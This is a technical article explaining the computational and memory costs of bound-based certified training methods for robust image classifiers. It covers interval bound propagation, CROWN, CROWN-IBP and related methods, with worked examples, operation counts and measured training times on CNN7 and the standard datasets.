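# Computational and memory cost of bound-based training losses

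## What a bound-based training loss is and how its cost is counted

A bound-based training loss is a training objective for neural networks whose answers must stay correct under small changes to the input. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its error on a set of examples, while training on a bound-based loss lowers a computed upper limit on the error that any small change to those examples could cause. Researchers call this certified training. A separate program, the verifier, can then prove that the trained network is robust on many inputs. Testing can't prove this because it may miss a counterexample. Certified training takes extra computation because the limit must be recomputed for every example at every step. The least demanding method in common use roughly doubles the computation per step, and others multiply it many times over.

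### The robust loss

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer. Certified training needs a precise definition of "small", and nearly all of this literature requires that no input value change by more than a perturbation radius ε. The allowed inputs around an image x are all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, a box-shaped set called the ℓ∞ ball. A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can shift independently by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

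Training a robust network then means solving a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct class, and f_θ(x′) for the network's raw scores (logits), one per class. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the robust loss, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause.

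Nobody trains on the exact robust loss, because computing it is NP-hard. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, credit the hardness result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and point out that deciding whether a network is robust at one input is as hard as computing the robust loss there. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran a leading verifier on networks that they had trained to be easy to verify, and it still needed 7.4 seconds per image on average. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 training images would take more than four days, and a training run makes well over a hundred passes.

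An attack searches the box for a point with high loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts at a random point in the box, steps in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the box if the step has left it, and repeats. The loss at the final point cannot exceed the robust loss, but it can be much lower. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight for which 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts found no misclassified image within ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

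Training on attacked images produces networks that resist attacks, but verifiers fail to prove that these networks are robust. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained networks this way for *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods. They tried to verify the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and could not prove robustness for any of them.

### From margins to a bound on the loss

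A bound-based loss approaches the maximum from above, and it does so through margins. The margin against a wrong class i is the score of the correct class minus the score of class i, $z_i = f_y - f_i$. The network classifies an input correctly as long as every margin is positive. Cross-entropy depends on the scores only through these differences:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-z_i}\Big)$$

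The loss rises whenever a margin falls. So if a program finds a lower bound $\underline{z}_i$ on each wrong class's margin over the whole box, putting those bounds into the loss formula gives a value at least as large as the robust loss.

With three classes, an unaltered image with margins of 2 and 3 has a loss of log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³), about 0.17. If the program finds that the margins stay above 0.5 and −0.2 inside the box, no allowed change can push the loss above log(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁰·²), about 1.04. The −0.2 doesn't settle whether an allowed change can cause a misclassification, because the second margin might actually turn negative or its lower bound might just be loose. Even with the exact minimum of each margin, the bound on the loss would usually be somewhat loose, because the formula assumes that a single input minimises both margins, which is rarely true.

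A network with K classes has K − 1 margins to bound for every image. Each margin is a difference of two scores, and each score is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the program can merge the subtraction into the final layer and bound the margins directly. Gowal and colleagues show that this gives tighter bounds than bounding each score separately and then subtracting.

Gradient descent also needs the derivative of the bound with respect to each weight, so the bound must be differentiable. Sums, products, absolute values and maxima are differentiable enough for this purpose. A complete verifier, which settles a case by splitting it into subcases, returns only a yes or a no, so it provides no gradient. The bound must also be recomputed after every step, because the weights change, and for each image, because each image has its own box. Training therefore repeats the bound computation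 tens of thousands of times.

The tightest bounds that are practical to compute have not so far worked best for training. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) computes a lower and an upper value for every neuron, layer by layer. It is the loosest bound in regular use and takes the least compute, yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the network adapts during training until the loose bound is fairly tight for that network. Several newer losses mix interval bounds with attacks and no longer guarantee an upper limit on the robust loss, but they run the same bound computations, so their compute and memory use should be counted too.

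### The standard network and the standard datasets

Compute and memory figures from different papers can be compared because most authors train the same network, CNN7. It is based on the largest of three models in the work of Gowal and colleagues. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) later added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance, after every layer but the last.

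CNN7 has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. All convolutions use 3×3 filters with a padding of one pixel, so a layer with stride 1 keeps the image's width and height, and a layer with stride 2 halves them. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, follows each layer except the last. The sizes below are for a 32×32 colour image and ten classes, and the weight counts leave out biases and normalisation parameters.

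| Layer | Output shape | Values per image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 filters, stride 1 | 32×32×64 | 65,536 | 1,728 |
| Convolution, 64 filters, stride 1 | 32×32×64 | 65,536 | 36,864 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 2 | 16×16×128 | 32,768 | 73,728 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 1 | 16×16×128 | 32,768 | 147,456 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 1 | 16×16×128 | 32,768 | 147,456 |
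| Fully connected | 512 | 512 | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected (output) | 10 | 10 | 5,120 |

That makes 229,888 hidden neurons and about 17.2 million weights, in line with the 230,000 and 17 million that Gowal and colleagues report for their version. One fully connected layer holds almost 98% of the weights, while the convolutions hold nearly all the neurons. Bounding methods attach extra numbers to neurons, so their memory use becomes a problem in the early convolutions, which have 65,536 values each.

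Most published results come from three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and TinyImageNet contains a selection of images from the larger ImageNet collection. The step counts below assume the usual batch sizes of 256 images for MNIST and 128 for the other two.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28×28, grey | 32×32, colour | 64×64, colour |
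| Classes (K) | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Images for evaluation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual ε | 0.1 and 0.3 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 1/255 |
| Hidden neurons in CNN7 | 176,128 | 229,888 | 819,712 |
| Steps per epoch | 235 | 391 | 782 |

For TinyImageNet, the fifth convolution has stride 2 instead of 1, which keeps the large fully connected layer at its CIFAR-10 size. The network still has 3.6 times as many hidden neurons as the CIFAR-10 version and 20 times as many classes. Papers occasionally use a version of ImageNet scaled down to 64×64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

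### Units of cost

The basic unit of time is T, the time one ordinary training step takes. Each step consists of a forward pass, which computes the outputs for a batch, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Shi and colleagues timed an ordinary epoch (one pass through the training images) of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 30.0 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The epoch has 391 steps, so T is about 77 milliseconds. T differs on other hardware, so multiples of T are easier to compare across papers than seconds are. De Palma and colleagues warn that the training times they collected from earlier publications, which were measured on different machines, give only a rough indication of each method's overhead.

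Two further quantities multiply T: the number of classes K, when a method repeats work for each output, and the number of attack steps M, counted across all restarts. An attack of 8 steps from each of 3 starting points has M = 24. Mao and colleagues put a training step at 2T with interval bounds and at (M + 1)T with PGD, since each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass.

These counts are more useful for showing how a cost grows than for predicting running time. With M = 24, PGD training should take 12.5 times as long as training with interval bounds. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the same authors measured totals of 28,000 seconds for PGD training and 12,000 seconds for interval bounds, a ratio of 2.3. Part of the gap probably arises because an attack step needs gradients only for the input, not for the 17 million weights. Measured times, where they exist, are more reliable than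 the formula.

The memory needed for hidden values grows with the number of neurons and the batch size, because the GPU has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. At four bytes per value, one set of CNN7's hidden values takes 0.92 MB per CIFAR-10 image and 118 MB for a batch of 128. The software stores more than one set, because normalisation and ReLU have their own outputs. The weights, their gradients and the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps for each weight take about 275 MB at any batch size. A bounding method adds to the memory for hidden values, since it stores additional numbers for every neuron of every image.

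### Four separate bills

The first two quantities to count are time per step and memory per step, and a user can to some extent reduce one by increasing the other. When a batch did not fit on their single GPU, Shi and colleagues processed it in pieces and added up the gradients before updating the weights, which saves memory but usually makes training somewhat slower.

The third factor is the number of training steps. A common CIFAR-10 schedule of 160 epochs takes 62,560 steps to train one network. Certified training is sensitive to its settings, so researchers train many networks and keep a few. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. With plain interval bounds on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the search took 96 hours on NVIDIA H100s, data-centre GPUs far faster than the one used for the 77-millisecond figure.

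The fourth item to count is verification of the finished network, which can take a long time even when training is fast. In the same experiment, verifying the eleven best networks took another 226 hours, more than twice as long as training all 300. The ratio of verification time to training time depends heavily on the benchmark. For a single network trained with interval bounds, Mao and colleagues report 12,000 seconds of training and 130,000 seconds of verification on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. On TinyImageNet, training took 67,000 seconds and verification took 4,900.

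## The cost of interval bounds

Two groups introduced interval bounds as a training loss in 2018. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) adapted abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. The paper described several kinds of set, which trade precision against speed, the simplest being a box with one interval per neuron. Gowal and colleagues used only boxes. They changed the loss, bounded the margins directly through the final layer, and raised ε slowly during training, which makes the run longer but adds no computation to each step. On most of their benchmarks, interval training with these changes beat methods with much tighter bounds.

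### Affine layers

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Fully connected layers have this form, and so do convolutions, whose matrix consists mostly of zeros and repeated entries. Suppose that each input value of the layer lies between a known lower bound l and a known upper bound u. An output is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight sits at its lower bound. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. The output bounds in this sign-split form are

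$$\overline{y} = W^+u + W^-l + b, \qquad \underline{y} = W^+l + W^-u + b$$

Each bound is exact for its own output because some point in the input box reaches it. But computing the bounds takes four matrix products per layer, compared with one in an ordinary forward pass.

Gowal and colleagues halve this by describing each interval by its centre c = (u + l)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. Substituting u = c + r and l = c − r into the upper bound gives

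$$W^+(c+r) + W^-(c-r) + b = (W^+ + W^-)\,c + (W^+ - W^-)\,r + b = Wc + b + |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The lower bound is the same with a minus sign before |W|r. So the new centre is Wc + b, the new radius is |W|r, and two products are enough.

The sign-split form wastes at least half of its multiplications, because every weight is zero in either W⁺ or W⁻ and standard GPU matrix routines still multiply by the zeros.

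### ReLU and batch normalisation

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the input bounds l and u gives the output bounds, max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). This takes two evaluations instead of one. The same rule covers other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

ReLU needs lower and upper bounds, while the affine layer takes less computation with centres and radii. The program therefore converts from centre and radius to lower and upper bounds and back at every ReLU. The conversions take six operations per neuron, each an addition, subtraction or halving. Gowal and colleagues accept this overhead because the affine layers usually account for most of the computation.

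Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each value, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. With μ and σ fixed, this is an affine layer with a single weight per value:

$$c' = \gamma\,\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad r' = \frac{|\gamma|}{\sigma}\,r$$

In CNN7 it comes between the affine layer and the ReLU, so the interval can stay in centre-and-radius form through both steps.

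During training, μ and σ are statistics of the current batch. Mao and colleagues describe the best practice as computing them from the unaltered images and reusing them for the bounds, which requires an ordinary forward pass alongside the interval computation. The interval centres can't replace that pass, because after the first ReLU they are no longer the network's ordinary values. For example, ReLU turns the interval [−5, 7], with centre 1, into [0, 7], with centre 3.5, but it leaves an ordinary value of 1 unchanged.

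### A worked network

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, one output and no biases. Its weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

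The input is (0, 1) and ε is 2, so the first input value can lie anywhere in [−2, 2] and the second anywhere in [−1, 3]. Xu and colleagues use the sign-split form. The centre-and-radius form leads to the same intervals:

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | [−2, 2], [−1, 3] |
| After W₁ | (1, 4) | (6, 14) | [−5, 7], [−10, 18] |
| After ReLU | (3.5, 9) | (3.5, 9) | [0, 7], [0, 18] |
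| After W₂ | (−4, 16) | (32, 16) | [−36, 28], [0, 32] |
| After ReLU | (14, 16) | (14, 16) | [0, 28], [0, 32] |
| After W₃ | −12 | 44 | [−56, 32] |

In the second row, for example, the first neuron's centre is 2·0 + 1·1 = 1 and its radius is 2·2 + 1·2 = 6. The second neuron has a negative weight, but the radius uses absolute values, so it is 3·2 + 4·2 = 14. The final row proves that the output stays between −56 and 32 for every allowed input change.

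The three weight matrices have ten entries in total, so an ordinary forward pass takes ten multiplications. The counts below don't include computing |W|, W⁺ and W⁻, which the program needs to do only once per batch.

| Operation | Ordinary pass | Centre and radius | Sign-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Additions inside layers | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| ReLU evaluations | 4 | 8 | 8 |
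| Conversions between forms | 0 | 26 | 4 |

In a network this small, the conversions cancel more than half of what the centre-and-radius form saves inside the layers. Each neuron has only two inputs, so its six conversion operations outnumber its four multiplications. In CNN7, an ordinary forward pass on one CIFAR-10 image takes about 151 million multiplications, or roughly 655 per hidden neuron. The centre-and-radius form raises that to about 1,310 per neuron, so the six conversion operations add less than half a percent.

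### Why the cost is a constant multiple

If an affine layer takes n multiplications in an ordinary forward pass, the interval version takes 2n, plus a few operations for each value entering or leaving the layer. An interval forward pass through the whole network therefore takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, whatever the network's size.

Interval bounds also double the work in the backward pass. An ordinary affine layer needs two backward products, one for the gradient with respect to its inputs and one for its weights. With the forward product, that makes three. An interval layer has two forward products, Wc and |W|r, and each needs two backward products, which makes six in total. (For |W|r, the program also multiplies each weight's gradient by the sign of that weight, which adds little computation.) Doubling the number of products from three to six gives the estimate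 of 2T per step that Mao and colleagues use.

That estimate covers only the bounds. If a network with batch normalisation needs one more forward pass for its statistics, the count rises to seven products per layer, or about 2.3T. Many training losses also include the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, end training with equal weight on the ordinary loss and the bound. The ordinary loss then needs a backward pass too, which brings the total to nine products per layer, or 3T.

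The number of classes K has little effect on any of these counts. An ordinary pass already computes K outputs, and the interval pass doubles that work, as it does for the rest of the network. One interval pass covers every class, because all K − 1 margins are computed from the same intervals in the last hidden layer. For CNN7 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the final layer accounts for about 102,000 of the roughly 439 million multiplications in an ordinary pass, or 0.02%.

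Interval bounds don't require a full pass for each output, so in 2018 Gowal and colleagues could already train on the 64×64 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used a WideResNet with 1.8 million hidden neurons, almost eight times as many as CNN7 has on CIFAR-10. A method that does a full pass's work for each output would need the computation of 1,000 passes on the same dataset.

### Measured slowdown

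Xu and colleagues measured how long an epoch takes with and without interval bounds. They trained four networks on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using four NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti cards with 44 GB of memory in total. Ordinary and interval training used the same batch size, 256 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on TinyImageNet. One network was CNN7 with batch normalisation. The other three have more complicated connections. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, while WideResNet and ResNeXt add a block's input to its output. The slowdowns in the last column are the ratios of the measured seconds.

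| Dataset | Network | Ordinary (s per epoch) | Interval bounds (s per epoch) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN7 | 11.89 | 22.23 | 1.87× |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 22.07 | 54.40 | 2.46× |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 19.39 | 43.65 | 2.25× |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 14.78 | 32.44 | 2.19× |
| TinyImageNet | CNN7 | 56.70 | 112.09 | 1.98× |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | 135.17 | 318.77 | 2.36× |
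| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 133.11 | 407.74 | 3.06× |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | 92.63 | 191.34 | 2.07× |

Xu and colleagues print 2.55× for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, but their own times give 2.25×.

All eight slowdowns are between 1.87 and 3.06, close to what the operation counts predict. CNN7's slowdown is slightly under 2, probably because some of the work in a training step, such as loading images and updating the weights, takes the same time with or without bounds. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 200 makes little difference for three of the four networks. WideResNet's slowdown rises from 2.25 to 3.06, but its TinyImageNet version also has layers two and a half times as wide, so the extra classes are an unlikely cause.

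Gowal and colleagues found a similar ratio on much smaller hardware and a much smaller network. On one Titan Xp card, an epoch of MNIST took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, or 2.3 times as long. Training on PGD attacks with seven steps, which is fairly short for an attack, took 8.5 seconds, more than twice as long as interval training.

Comparing methods at a fixed batch size somewhat understates the slowdown from interval training, because ordinary training needs less memory and so can process more images at once and use the GPUs more efficiently. Xu and colleagues also timed every method at the largest batch that fit in memory. The time for an ordinary DenseNet epoch on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.07 to 9.23 seconds, but the interval version only fell from 54.40 to 37.25, which raised the slowdown from a factor of 2.46 to 4.04. Across the eight cases,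 the range of slowdowns widened to between 1.47 and 4.42. The fixed-batch figures are still the better guide to an actual training run, because researchers choose the batch size partly for its effect on accuracy, and the usual 128 or 256 is far below the maximum for most of the networks.

### What the low cost gives up

Interval bounds take little computation because they record only a range for each neuron, not which neurons can reach their limits together. In the worked network, an output of −56 would require the second hidden layer to produce 28 and 0, but the 28 requires the first neuron of the first hidden layer to equal 7, and the 0 requires it to equal 0. Checking each linear piece of the network gives a true output range of about [−33, 18.9], so the interval [−56, 32] is 70% wider than necessary. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and Mao and colleagues describe the growth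 as exponential in the depth of the network. Training on the bound removes much of the excess width, but some remains when ε is small. For their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues could prove an error rate of at most 68.44% with interval bounds and 67.96% with a far slower solver. At ε = 2/255, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%, so the solver proved robustness for about an additional 6% of the test images. A tighter bound must track how neurons depend on their shared inputs. Linear relaxations do this, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, say they can make training up to hundreds of times slower.

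## The cost of linear bounds and the number of outputs

A linear bound limits a neuron's value from below and above by two linear functions of the input. Unlike an interval, it describes how strongly the neuron depends on each input value, so opposite effects of the same input can cancel before the program computes a final range. Methods that compute such bounds are called linear relaxation methods. They need a list of coefficients where intervals need two numbers, and the computation and memory they require depend mostly on how many neurons and outputs the program bounds this way.

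### Two lines for every ReLU

Affine layers are already linear, so the program only has to replace the ReLUs. Suppose it knows that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the ReLU always gives 0, and if l is at least 0, it always gives z. The ReLU is then linear over the whole range and the program can use it as it stands. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, because its ReLU has a kink inside the range. The program encloses the kinked curve between two straight lines:

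$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z,0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper line joins the curve's two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope α from 0 to 1. In the worked network, the first neuron has the range [−5, 7], so its upper line is (7/12)(z + 5), or about 0.583z + 2.917.

Methods differ in the slope of the lower line. CROWN (2018) uses a slope of 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Xu and colleagues point out that a slope of 0 always gives a relaxation at least as tight as intervals. The choice makes almost no difference to computing time but can change the bound a great deal.

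### The backward pass

CROWN and its relatives start at the outputs and work back to the input. To find a lower bound on one margin, the program first writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs. The coefficients form a row a, and the bias is a constant d. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It removes a layer of ReLUs. Where a coefficient is positive, it replaces the ReLU with its lower line, and where a coefficient is negative, with its upper line. Each coefficient is multiplied by the slope of its line, and d grows by the coefficient times the line's intercept.
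2. It removes an affine layer. Substituting Wh + b for the layer's output turns the row a into aW and adds a·b to d.
3. It repeats these two steps until the row contains coefficients of the input values.
4. It evaluates the linear function over the box of allowed inputs. The function is lowest when every input value moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which gives

$$\underline{z} = a\cdot x + d - \varepsilon\sum_j |a_j|$$

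For an upper bound, the program swaps the two lines in step 1 and adds the last term instead of subtracting it. To bound several outputs, it stacks their rows into a matrix with one row per output and one column per neuron of the current layer.

### The worked network again

The lines in step 1 require a range for every hidden neuron, and the interval pass has already supplied these. The first hidden layer has the ranges [−5, 7] and [−10, 18], and the second has [−36, 28] and [0, 32]. Three of the four neurons are unstable. The fourth never goes below 0, so its ReLU changes nothing. With a lower slope of 0, the method that Xu and colleagues use for this network produces these rows and constants:

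| Stage | Lower bound: row | Constant | Upper bound: row | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from W₃ | (−2, 1) | 0 | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| Second ReLU layer | (−0.875, 1) | −31.5 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| W₂ | (−1.5, 2.75) | −31.5 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| First ReLU layer | (−0.875, 0) | −35.875 | (1.167, 0.643) | 12.262 |
| W₁ | (−1.75, −0.875) | −35.875 | (0.405, 3.738) | 12.262 |

In the second line, for example, the coefficient −2 is negative, so the lower bound uses the upper line of a neuron with the range [−36, 28]. That line has slope 28/64 = 0.4375 and intercept 15.75, and multiplying both by −2 gives the coefficient −0.875 and the constant −31.5.

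Evaluating the last line at the input (0, 1) with ε = 2 gives a lower bound of −0.875 − 35.875 − 2·(1.75 + 0.875) = −42 and an upper bound of 3.738 + 12.262 + 2·(0.405 + 3.738), or about 24.3. Interval bounds give a range of [−56, 32], and the true range is about [−33, 18.9], so the linear bounds remove about 60% of the excess width.

The lower bound improves because of cancellation at W₂. The first neuron of the first hidden layer affects the output through both neurons of the second, with coefficients of −3.5 and +2. The backward pass combines these into a single coefficient of −1.5 before computing any bounds, while the interval pass bounds the two paths separately and uses the worst case for each.

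With CROWN's usual lower slopes, the same procedure would do worse than intervals. Both neurons of the first hidden layer would get a lower slope of 1, since 7 > 5 and 18 > 10, and the lower bound on the output would fall to −66. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found the same effect in a CIFAR-10 network they trained with interval bounds. Intervals left 70.10% of 100 test images misclassified or unproved at ε = 8/255. Adding a backward pass raised this to 85.66% with the usual slopes and lowered it to 70.01% with a lower slope of 0. The usual rule keeps the area between the lines small, but a line of slope 1 is below 0 for negative inputs, where intervals correctly use 0 as the minimum.

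### Why each output needs its own pass

For each row, the backward pass takes about as much computation as backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. Both multiply the row by each weight matrix in turn. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies by the ReLU's derivative, which is 0 or 1, while the bound uses the slope of a line.

Computing a gradient takes only one row, however many classes there are. The loss is a single number, and its derivatives with respect to the K scores can be combined into one row at the start, because every score uses the same ReLU derivatives on the way back. Linear bounds require a separate row for each margin, because at a given neuron one margin may have a positive coefficient and need the lower line, while another has a negative coefficient and needs the upper line. Adding the rows first would bound the sum of the margins, which constrains any single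 margin only weakly.

In the worked network, one row takes four multiplications by the entries of W₂ and four by those of W₁, eight in total. If the network had ten classes instead of one output, the lower bounds on its nine margins would take 72 multiplications, compared with eight for a gradient. The interval pass through the hidden layers would still take 16. Training doesn't need upper bounds on the margins, and Zhang and colleagues note that leaving them out halves the work of the backward pass.

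The same count gives an estimate for a whole training step. Each row of the backward pass needs three matrix products per layer, the same as an ordinary step, and the interval pass needs six. With K − 1 rows, a step needs 3(K − 1) + 6 = 3(K + 1) products per layer, K + 1 times the ordinary number. A step should therefore take about 11T on CIFAR-10 and 201T on TinyImageNet.

### Where the hidden ranges come from

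That estimate assumes that the ranges of the hidden neurons come from intervals. The original CROWN computes these ranges with backward passes too. It treats each hidden neuron in turn as an output, and it starts with the earliest layers because each pass needs the ranges of all the layers before it. If one ordinary pass through the network takes time r and there are N neurons to bound, full CROWN takes O(Nr) time. Zhang and colleagues reach the same result by counting operations. In a network of L layers with n neurons each, an ordinary pass takes on the order of Ln² multiplications, and full CROWN takes about Ln times as many.

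In the worked network, full CROWN would run extra passes from the two neurons of the second hidden layer. These passes would tighten one neuron's range from [0, 32] to [0, 24.3], but the output bounds would stay the same because that neuron is stable with either range.

*Forward mode* works in the opposite direction, starting at the input. It gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the input values, computed from the previous layer's functions. Each function has D_x coefficients, where D_x is the input dimension, so the cost is O(D_x r). Xu and colleagues use forward mode to get bounds of [−56, 24.3] for the worked network. The lower bound is no better than with intervals, because forward mode bounds the two neurons of the second hidden layer separately and misses the cancellation at W₂. Xu and colleagues suggest that forward mode may suit networks with few inputs and many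 outputs, such as image generators.

Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for all hidden layers and runs the backward pass only from the final outputs. Its complexity is O(Kr). The table applies the three formulas to CNN7, leaving out constant factors such as the one from computing both lower and upper bounds on hidden neurons.

| Method | Cost | Multiple of r on CIFAR-10 | Multiple of r on TinyImageNet |
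|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | O(Kr) | 10 | 200 |
| Forward mode | O(D_x r) | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Full CROWN | O(Nr) | about 230,000 | about 820,000 |

The figures for full CROWN are somewhat too high, since a pass from an early layer crosses fewer layers. But no realistic correction would make full CROWN usable as a training loss on this network. CNN7's first two convolutions have 65,536 neurons each, so a matrix with a row for each neuron in one and a column for each neuron in the other has 4.3 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 17 GB of memory for a single image.

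Full CROWN also uses GPUs inefficiently. Zhang and colleagues explain that GPUs have no efficient operation for merging two convolutions with a relaxed ReLU layer between them, so programs either expand the small filters into large matrices or use sparse matrices, which GPUs process slowly. CROWN-IBP avoids this problem because it starts from the small fully connected final layer and can pass the rows back through each convolution with a transposed convolution, a standard and fast GPU operation.

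### Early attempts to cut the cost

Before CROWN-IBP, Wong and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for the hidden ranges by estimating them. Their method bounds every hidden neuron much as full CROWN does, and its computation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons. The computationally heavy part is the sum Σ|a_j| in step 4, which seems to require every coefficient of every neuron's row.

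They estimate this sum with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If the entries of a vector R are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the median of |a·R| over many such vectors equals Σ|a_j|. The program can therefore send a fixed number of random vectors forward through the relaxed network and take a median at each neuron, without writing out the rows. A similar estimate covers the intercepts of the ReLU lines, for which the program starts new random vectors at every ReLU layer. With a fixed number of vectors, the computation grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons. Memory use also falls, because gradients only have to flow back through the vectors that supply the medians.

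Random projections give an estimate that may be lower than the true bound, so training no longer minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the robust loss. Wong and colleagues compute the exact bound after training, when the program doesn't have to store anything for gradients. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a small network had a certified error of 4.48% when trained with the exact bound and 4.99% when trained with random projections. With ten random vectors, an epoch on this network took less than a minute and under 700 MB on one GTX 1080 Ti card. Training with the exact bound had previously taken hours and gigabytes of memory.

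Larger networks remained slow. With 50 random vectors, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds for a network with 6,244 hidden neurons and 1,685 seconds for a residual network with 107,496. The number of neurons rose 17-fold and the time 35-fold. This growth is far below quadratic but faster than linear, probably because the residual network is also deeper. Training the residual network for 60 epochs takes about 28 hours, and CNN7 has more than twice as many hidden neurons as that network.

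In 2021, Lyu and colleagues instead shortened the backward passes. In their relaxed version of CROWN, a pass goes back a fixed number of layers, then substitutes the linear functions of the input that already bound the neurons of the layer it has reached. *Linear bound propagation* (LBP) is the version that goes back a single layer. For a network of m layers, its computation grows with m rather than m². It also stores only the coefficients that link each layer to the input, rather than those that link every pair of layers.

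The constant in this linear growth is still large, because each neuron has a coefficient for every input value. Lyu and colleagues note that LBP is similar to forward mode. For one CIFAR-10 image, the coefficients of CNN7's first layer would take about 0.8 GB for the lower bounds alone, compared with 2.4 MB for the nine rows of CROWN-IBP.

The methods were timed on a normally trained MNIST network, using one GTX TITAN X card. CROWN-LBP uses LBP for the hidden layers and a full backward pass for the outputs.

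| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.011 |
| LBP | 0.027 |
| CROWN-LBP | 0.032 |
| Full CROWN | 0.25 |

LBP was about nine times as fast as full CROWN but took more than twice as long as CROWN-IBP. Lyu and colleagues used LBP to verify finished networks and trained with intervals or CROWN-IBP. On the CIFAR-10 network described above, even CROWN-LBP only reduced the share of misclassified or unproved images from 70.10% to 69.98%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to interval training, which leaves most neurons with an input range entirely below 0. Every method treats such a neuron as a constant 0, so tighter lines can improve little. In an ordinarily trained network, by contrast, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable.

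### Measured training times

Zhang and colleagues compared total training times for intervals, CROWN-IBP and the method of Wong and colleagues, which used 50 random vectors. They trained each network below on one RTX 2080 Ti card, except the last, the largest model of Gowal and colleagues, which they trained on four.

| Dataset | Network | Intervals (s) | CROWN-IBP (s) | Random projections (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
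| MNIST | 2 convolutions, 4–8 filters | 245 | 371 | 1,708 |
| MNIST | 4 convolutions, 16–32 filters | 364 | 954 | 35,518 |
| MNIST | 3 convolutions, 64–128 filters | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 |
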